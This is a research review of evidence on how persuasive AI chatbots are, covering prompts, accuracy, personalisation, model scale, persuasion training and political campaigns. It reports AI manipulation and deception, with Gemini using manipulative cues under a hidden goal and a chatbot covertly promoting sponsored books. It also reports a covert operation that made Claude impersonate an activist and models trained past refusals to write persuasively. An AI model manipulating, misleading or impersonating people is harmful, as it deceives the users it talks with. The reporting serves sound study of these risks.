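Chen and colleagues gave newer models either the same information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade. On average across models, the information prompt had no clear advantage, and it made OpenAI's models considerably less persuasive. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of participants who took the chatbot's side.

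| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

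The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the margins of error and could be due to chance. The drop for GPT is less likely to be due to chance because it is larger and appeared in both experiments.

To find out what the chatbots were doing differently, the researchers had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers was not related to opinion change. Opinions moved most when the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and least when it rebutted the user or hedged. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often, which might be why it was so persuasive. These are only correlations, though, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the user already sounds convinced, or argue back because the user is resisting.

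The information prompt may have less to add now because newer models supply many facts without it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model using a persuasion prompt and some of the issues from the *Science* experiments. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. When Poungpeth and colleagues told models to be persuasive in simulated conversations, the models relied even more on the information-based techniques they already used most. This could explain why the information prompt stopped helping, though not why it made GPT worse.

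Chen and colleagues measured how prominent the sources and numbers were, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted factual claims, and a reply can make ten of those without citing anything. So I think the newer results are good evidence that asking a model for facts is an unreliable way to make it more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the number of claims doesn't matter.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

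Two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* provide the evidence that facts help less in getting people to act than in changing their opinions. Chatbots urged British participants to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, using their own name and email address. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But the share of people who signed rose by 12 percentage points with the information prompt and 13 with the others.

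The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to sign. Giving facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the strategies, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (0.85) but not with the change in signing (−0.16). With only eight strategies, a moderate relationship with signing could easily have gone unnoticed.

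Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. This may be because someone who already opposes nuclear weapons is ready to sign when asked, without needing more facts about them. Information still raised signing substantially. Facts about what an action would achieve, like those in the Save the Children appeals, worked better than facts about the issue.

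### The cost in accuracy

If a persuader benefits from making many claims, it matters how many of them are true. In the *Science* experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted anything above 50 as accurate. By that standard 81% of the claims were accurate. The most persuasive prompt made the most persuasive models much less reliable, as these shares of inaccurate claims show:

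| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 22% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 30% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 18% | 28% |

In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conversations, it averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first group, compared with about one overall. A plausible reason is that a model runs out of well-established facts and starts using doubtful ones, although the experiments didn't test this.

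The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* summarises the result as a general trade-off in which more persuasive models tend to be less accurate, but there are exceptions. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations also made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

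Falsehoods don't seem to explain the models' persuasiveness either. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

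Inaccurate claims didn't seem to be any less persuasive than accurate ones. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that both kinds were about equally associated with opinion change and with people's sense of having learned a lot. They also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), which is understandable, since few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

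In that contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Accuracy also varied by political side in Lin and colleagues' study, where chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai note that this can happen even when models are explicitly instructed to be truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters unintentionally just by telling a chatbot to make its case.

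### Personalisation

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. Many people have worried about this kind of personalisation, and similar fears followed the publicity around Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy associated with targeted political messages in 2016. In the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models to use this information along with nine further details, including age, gender, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

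The comparison may understate how much tailoring matters, because every chatbot could respond to what the participant typed. The experiments therefore estimated what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. Single messages can't adapt to a participant's replies, and the results for tailoring them are also mixed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive, though they warn that better methods might succeed. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from targeted messages.

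Some studies have found larger effects. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than generic ones. The paper reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. When GPT-4 didn't have them either, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that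 could be due to chance.

This doesn't establish that the personal details made the difference. The original paper reported a significant gap between the two versions of GPT-4, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. Because that range includes both a large benefit and none at all, the study doesn't really contradict the much more precise estimate from the *Science* experiments.

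The studies also measured different things. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that Matz and colleagues' outcomes included how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they would pay or donate. People can like a message more without changing their minds. In experiments on charitable giving described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations.

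The effect of personalisation may also depend on the kind of information used to tailor the message. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings may conflict because some researchers tailored messages to demographics or initial opinions and others to personality or moral values. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies.

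The small average benefit of personalisation also makes it less likely that extra claims persuade because one of them happens to be the right argument for that person. If each person had one argument that would win them over, a chatbot that knew their politics and their reasons should have been able to lead with it, and personalisation should have helped a lot. This reasoning does not hold if the profiles contained too little to identify the argument, or if the chatbots could find it just as easily by talking to the person.

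## Whether more capable models are more persuasive

AI models have become much better at mathematics, programming and science, and many people expect them to become better at persuasion too. A model can be "more capable" in three senses. Its developer may have used more computation to pre-train it. Researchers call this scale and usually measure it as effective compute, the estimated number of arithmetic operations in pre-training. The model may also do better across a wide range of tasks, which is called general capability and can come from scale, better data or better post-training. Or somebody may have trained it specifically to change people's minds. A company's new model usually differs from its old one in both scale and general capability, so comparing the two can't show which difference made the new one more persuasive.

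### Early evidence from single messages

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how model size affects persuasion. It used written messages rather than conversations. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues in spring 2024, then surveyed 25,982 people, some of whom had first read one of these messages or one by a human researcher. A message from a model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (adjustable connections), moved opinion by 5.77 points.

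Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added 2.9 points to the effect (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm), so going from 10 to 100 billion parameters added only as much as going from 1 to 10 billion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced models. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

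The researchers tested what might explain the larger models' advantage. Messages were reliably more persuasive when they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, which small models often failed to do. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for whether messages met those three requirements, model size no longer reliably predicted persuasion either. The largest models already had perfect scores on the requirements, so the researchers expected single messages to stop getting more persuasive soon.

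That forecast is now mostly of historical interest because it concerned one-off messages from models that existed in early 2024. In conversation, a model also has to answer objections and find relevant facts as they come up. But two messages from the later *Science* experiments fit the forecast fairly well. GPT-4o's message moved British participants by 6.1 points, and the message from the much larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9.

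### Scale in conversation

The *Science* experiments used 17 models to measure how scale affects persuasion in conversation. For the open models, the researchers estimated effective compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. xAI's Grok-3 had the most compute, an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 64,000 times as many.

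Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect across all the models (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Because these models had very different post-training, the researchers also looked separately at the open models, which they had trained for conversation on the same 100,000 example dialogues. Among these, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). This is the best evidence that scale itself makes a model more persuasive, because the open models all had the same post-training.

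Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. There were few of these models and they covered a narrower range of sizes, so the estimate is imprecise. It doesn't show that scale stops mattering in commercial models. But the slope was significantly lower than among the open models, and some of the individual results are striking:

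| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 |

The companies haven't published these models' sizes, so the compute figures are outside estimates. Even if they are off by a factor of two or three, the most persuasive model was still not the largest.

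The 2024 paper and the *Science* paper both found the same basic pattern, in which multiplying a model's size by a given factor adds a fixed number of points, though the first stressed diminishing returns and the second stressed that larger models persuade better. The researchers also fitted a more flexible curve to the conversations, which could have revealed a levelling-off, but it predicted the results no better than a straight line.

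The line can be used to estimate what further scaling would achieve:

predicted gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

For a model with 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025, the predicted gain is about 3.2 points, with an uncertainty range of about 2.1 to 4.3. A gain of 3.2 points would raise the average effect from 10.6 points to 13.8. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two versions of GPT-4o directly, the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, although the researchers believed the two were equal in scale. That update took OpenAI less than eight months and added about as much persuasiveness as predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute.

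This comparison gives good reason to think that post-training can matter more than scale. It isn't evidence about training aimed at persuasion, because OpenAI was updating a general-purpose product and outsiders don't know what it was trying to improve. The newer version's rate of inaccurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points higher.

### Training a model to persuade

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to be persuasive. They tried two methods, both using earlier conversations in which they had measured how much each participant's opinion changed.

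The first method was imitation. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, meaning that they adjusted the models' connections so that the models would write more like the successful chatbots.

The second method used a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. Suppose a participant in a new conversation writes that private water companies are more efficient than public ones. The chatbot drafts at least 12 possible replies. One might give figures on leaks, another might ask about the participant's bills, and a third might describe a publicly owned company abroad. The reward model scores every draft, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score. This repeats at each later turn. The process selects among replies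 the chatbot can already write and doesn't train the chatbot itself.

Imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reward model added 2.32 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, and combining the two methods had no extra benefit. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

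The method had a much smaller effect on companies' own models, adding an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8 across two experiments. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may be too similar to give the reward model much to choose from.

A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a laptop, and anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. So a campaign or a foreign government doesn't need the largest models to build a highly persuasive chatbot. However, the small chatbot in the experiment also relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's paid service, to score a dozen drafts for every reply. The experiment didn't test whether a smaller reward model would work too, so it doesn't show that somebody could build such a system without OpenAI.

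Anyone training a persuasive model would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are expensive to collect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on these experiments, treats such data as sensitive. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute's policy prevents the researchers from sharing most transcripts of the contest in which AI competed against debaters and canvassers, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

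Someone without such data could use a better prompt instead, which takes far fewer resources. In the *Science* experiments, the information prompt increased persuasiveness by almost exactly as much as the reward model did for the open models, although the prompt hasn't consistently made newer models more persuasive.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found that imitation does help. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively until they trained it on text from conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court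 and whether to keep the penny.

Training on persuasive arguments raised the average opinion change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Training on the pairs added only 0.03 standard deviations, perhaps because they came from the same collection of arguments and contained little new information.

This result may seem to conflict with the *Science* result because the two studies started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and were instructed to persuade, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasive model with one that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. Dalmiere and colleagues also changed the instructions during training, from giving an honest opinion to making a text more persuasive, which may account for some of the gain.

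The study also found that, on average, texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, even though GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and had information about the reader. This is hard to believe, because most other experiments have found models of that generation persuasive. The study's own follow-up analysis, which takes people's starting opinions into account, also puts GPT-4 clearly ahead of the neutral text. For these reasons, and because the researchers didn't register their plans in advance, I would give the study much less weight than the *Science* experiments.

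### Comparing companies and generations

If general capability made models persuasive, the newest and most capable ones should usually be the most persuasive. Chen and colleagues believe that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their November 2025 experiment clearly ranked four models. As before, the figures are increases in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's side.

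| Model | Both issues | Minimum wage only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.7 |

The models ranked in the same order on immigration. People were randomly assigned to the models, which discussed the same issues with the same mix of prompts, so this is a fair comparison of the models as products. The gap between Claude and Grok on the minimum wage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could be. Refusals don't explain the ranking, since only one chatbot in the experiment declined to argue its side.

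But the ranking can't show why Claude did best, because the models differ in scale, training data, post-training and style as well as in general capability. Grok 4's performance doesn't fit well with the idea that capability is what matters. When xAI released the model in July 2025, the company reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That was about double the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier, but Grok 4 was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4 in August and came last in November.

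The claim about progress over time depends on comparing different experiments. An earlier study by a group that included the same three researchers found that Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as human campaign material, whereas the 2025 models were more persuasive than advertisements. Those studies had similar settings but different participants. The August and November experiments are also harder to compare because some participants already agreed with the chatbot in August, whereas none did in November, and only Grok 4, of the seven models, was tested both times.

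Grok 4 can still serve as a rough baseline. If newer models are more persuasive, they should beat it by more than their predecessors did. The next table shows how much more persuasive each company's model was than Grok 4 on the minimum wage.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |
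| Google | 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |

All three companies' leads grew, as one would expect if the newer models were more persuasive. But each change has a margin of error of roughly five points. The changes also all depend on Grok 4's results, so if Grok happened to do badly in November, every other model would seem to have improved. This is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive, and it doesn't show whether any gain came from general capability or from post-training.

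The contest with debaters and canvassers used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the three experiments on political opinions, all six received the same proposals and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Chen and colleagues also found Claude the most persuasive, on different issues and in a different country.

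The contest provides weaker evidence on whether newer generations of models are more persuasive, because not every model could take part in every experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, didn't exist when the first experiment began in October 2025. AI's average effect was about 13 or 14 points in all three experiments, with no meaningful difference between them, even though the last took place months after the others.

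The difference between those 13 or 14 points and the 9.4-point average in the *Science* experiments also doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in between. The later conversations were longer, every chatbot used the information prompt, and the debaters had chosen proposals they expected to argue well.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation, an ability related to persuasion. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly better than Google's previous models. It also reports clear improvements over the Gemini 2.5 models in biology and machine learning research. A model can therefore become more capable without becoming detectably better at manipulation, although a test like this could miss a small improvement.

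The UK AI Security Institute's view is closer to Chen and colleagues'. In December 2025 it reported that models were becoming more persuasive with scale and that targeted post-training could make them more so, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK. This probably isn't independent evidence, because the *Science* experiments, which reached the same two conclusions, were the institute's own work, as its *How do AI models persuade?* explains.

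Only the *Science* experiments isolate a single cause. They show that increasing scale makes models more persuasive when post-training is the same, and that post-training also affects persuasiveness among models of the same scale. No study varied general capability alone, and it's hard to see how one could, because developers improve capability by changing scale and training. The newest models in these experiments were current in spring 2026, and later ones may differ.

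A model's ability to persuade is also separate from its willingness to do so. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for things like radicalisation. The GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Claude is the most persuasive model in the political experiments, but Gemini might be more useful to someone trying to recruit extremists.

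### Whether there is a ceiling

Persuasion must have some upper limit, if only because nobody can go above 100 on a 100-point scale. The important question is whether AI is close to that limit.

Scale alone is unlikely to make models much more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, doubling the early 2025 models' average of 10.6 points would take about 4.6 million times as much compute, which no company could afford in the foreseeable future. Persuasiveness would keep rising with compute, but the expense would in practice limit it.

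Post-training and prompting are harder to predict. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, so the average conversation in 2025 was much less persuasive than those same models could be. Hackenburg and colleagues think their reward model could have done better. It chose only between replies written under the same prompt, so it could never switch from telling a story to citing evidence when the participant seemed to want facts. A company could go further than these experiments and train a leading model directly on changes in opinion, as companies already do with people's preferences between replies.

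However, the reward model's small effect on commercial models suggests that some of the easy gains have already been made. The contest with debaters also suggests this, because the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length. If the models had been winning through better reasoning or insight into people, some of that lead should have remained. GPT-4o could already write faster than anyone can read, so a newer model can't gain much by writing faster, though it might choose better arguments.

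People may also be hard to persuade beyond a certain point, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some theories of communication predict firm psychological limits. The limit probably varies by subject. In the 2024 study, messages about affirmative action had small effects and larger models did little better, while messages about healthcare for veterans had much larger effects and larger models had a bigger advantage. Models could be close to the limit on a question that people have argued about for decades, but still be able to become much more persuasive on one they have hardly considered.

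## Political influence in everyday use and in campaigns

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot that has been told to persuade them. Outside research, people usually start political conversations with chatbots because they want to know something. To persuade voters with a chatbot, a campaign first has to get them to talk to it.

### Influence nobody asked for

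Chatbots often use logical arguments even when nobody tells them to persuade. In an April 2026 audit, Poungpeth and colleagues turned 40 popular Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. AI models then played the users, replying in 15 styles such as asking for facts, venting or arguing back. The chatbots appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of Reddit comments on the same posts. Reddit commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

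The simulated user's style made little difference to how the chatbots argued, but the topic mattered. Chatbots offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall. About 21% of their ordinary replies prompted the user to reflect, compared with 3.7% when the researchers told them to be persuasive. Ordinary replies may therefore give people more opportunity to think than the replies in persuasion experiments.

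People don't seem to discuss politics with chatbots often. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed usage data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude, about the same as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. Few people seem to have been asking Claude how to vote, although Claude's users may not be typical and explanations can also be slanted.

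A slanted chatbot can still influence people who don't ask for its opinion. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment with partisan models (*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024), Republicans who talked with a liberal-leaning model became less supportive of conservative positions than those who talked with a neutral one. Only about 6% of participants had asked for the model's opinion. The results were similar among participants who had known nothing about the topics. But a conservative-leaning model had no detectable effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

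Commercial models can have a slant that nobody deliberately added. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ideological framing of answers to everyday political questions differs significantly between models. In a preregistered American experiment, the models' positions also influenced users' attitudes. According to the paper, a model's average position can be misleading. A model could be liberal overall but conservative on climate change, so researchers who expected it to move everyone to the left would miss some of its influence.

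The best evidence on everyday use is still the eight-week field experiment, in which the chatbot's covert slant had very little effect on people who used it for their own purposes.

Covert influence can be much stronger when people have no firm preference. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When using an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when using a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7%, but fewer than 15% of people noticed any bias.

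Most people care more about who governs them than about which novel they get, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would vote for president. They may be more relevant to a county council election in which a voter has heard of none of the candidates.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro uses fair means to influence people, in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated a policy or chose between two investment funds or two food supplements. They then talked with the model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one option.

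The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. In one version, its instructions told it to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The researchers then used another AI model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
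- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. A chatbot with a goal may therefore use manipulative techniques without being told to. The 8.8% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, where chatbots don't normally have a hidden goal.

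On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and got more people to agree to sign a petition. The two versions did about equally well, even though one used manipulative cues more than three times as often. Neither had a detectable effect on donations. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate improved some results but not others. For example, the manipulative model was better at getting people to switch to the other supplement, while the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

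People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, but they are a good reason not to measure a model's influence by counting manipulative cues.

The results also differed between countries. In India, people were more likely to commit to an action on policy or health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Most other experiments on AI persuasion took place in Western countries, so their results may not apply in India.

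### Spreading and correcting conspiracy theories

Persuasive chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand that followed people for two months after a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. As the title suggests, the reduction in belief lasted.

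In the later GPT-4o experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the model was nearly as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at arguing against one. This suggests that the truth does not have a large advantage in these conversations. Whether a chatbot strengthens or weakens belief in a conspiracy theory therefore depends heavily on who gives it its instructions.

A corrective conversation later undid the harm, but the researchers had arranged one for every participant. Outside an experiment, someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may not want to hear the case against it, and can easily find a chatbot that agrees with them.

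### Campaigns that text voters

American campaigns have begun to use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign supplies the system with information such as a candidate's biography and policies, according to *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a Campaigns & Elections article about Convos, which sells such a system. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, an NPR report on the midterm campaigns (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

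In the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The group targeted people it had identified as undecided. The chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record.

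According to the group, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but without a control group it is impossible to tell whether the chatbot gained her any votes. The 10,000 replies may overstate its reach, since some people may have written only a word or two.

By July, Convos was working with around 50 campaigns, up from 10 in 2025, and hoped to reach more than 100 during the year. Vector Political, another company, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5% to 2% of the people it contacts have a conversation that long.

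These figures come from companies with a product to sell, and they count messages rather than changed votes. They also date from before the November 2026 midterms, so they don't show how much campaigns used AI in the final weeks, when the effect of a conversation would have had less time to wear off before the vote. The campaigns using AI are hard to count because many of the companies' clients don't want to say publicly that they use it. Republicans seem to be adopting it faster than Democrats, according to the people Javaid interviewed.

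Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, worries that a campaign's chatbot could give voters false information, or that someone could get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Others doubt that AI can make political texting effective when voters already dislike it. One woman in Ohio told Javaid that she received up to five political texts a day and had no idea who was behind them.

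NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that both parties are also trying to influence what general-purpose chatbots tell voters. This could be a better way to reach people, because they have already decided to ask a question.

### Covert conversations

Covert operations have also used AI to talk with people. The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company found among its own users. One targeted Iranians, and Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group.

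The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his writing style. They then told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts.

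This method avoids one of the main problems campaigns face, which is that people can easily ignore a stranger's text. They tend to answer someone they know, and may already trust that person. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed anyone's mind, but profiles of people with a history of arrest could endanger them whether or not they were persuaded.

The other eight influence operations in the report mostly produced posts, articles, videos or broadcasts. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites that published at least 8,913 articles, with little sign of a real audience. Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came when state media distributed it. These findings may understate how effective covert operations are, because the company stopped some of them before they could build an audience and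 can't see operations that use other companies' models.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 5% of voters have one persuasive conversation with an AI, and that the people who do are 1.9 points more favourable to its side months later. That was the effect that remained in the contest between AI and human persuaders. The change in average opinion across all voters is:

share of voters reached × effect that remains = 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 points

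This is about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The 5% is an assumption, and an optimistic one for a texting campaign. To reach it at Wisconsin's reply rate, a campaign would have to text more than five times as many people as there are voters.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Scenario | Effect among people reached (points) | Change in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation months before the vote | 1.9 | 0.10 |
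| Four conversations, each adding half as much as the last | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Four conversations that add up in full | 7.6 | 0.38 |
| One conversation immediately before the vote | 12.9 | 0.65 |
| AI on one side and human persuaders on the other, each reaching a different 5% | 1.9 against 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Equally good AI on both sides, each reaching a different 5% | 1.9 against 1.9 | 0 |

The scenarios with four conversations are guesses, because the experiments haven't shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Timing probably matters more than the number of conversations. A conversation on the eve of an election could have nearly seven times the effect of one ten months earlier, so a campaign would benefit from waiting until the last few days to send its texts.

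A small average change in opinion can decide a close election. In a hypothetical electorate of a million people, 50,000 have a conversation months before the vote. If each one-point change in opinion made them one percentage point more likely to vote for the candidate, which is probably an overestimate, the candidate would gain 950 votes, or 1.9% of the 50,000. If all of these came from the opponent, the gap would change by 1,900 votes, enough to overturn a lead of 1,000 but not one of 20,000. A campaign can improve its chances by contacting only undecided voters in close races, although its opponents are likely to contact the same people.

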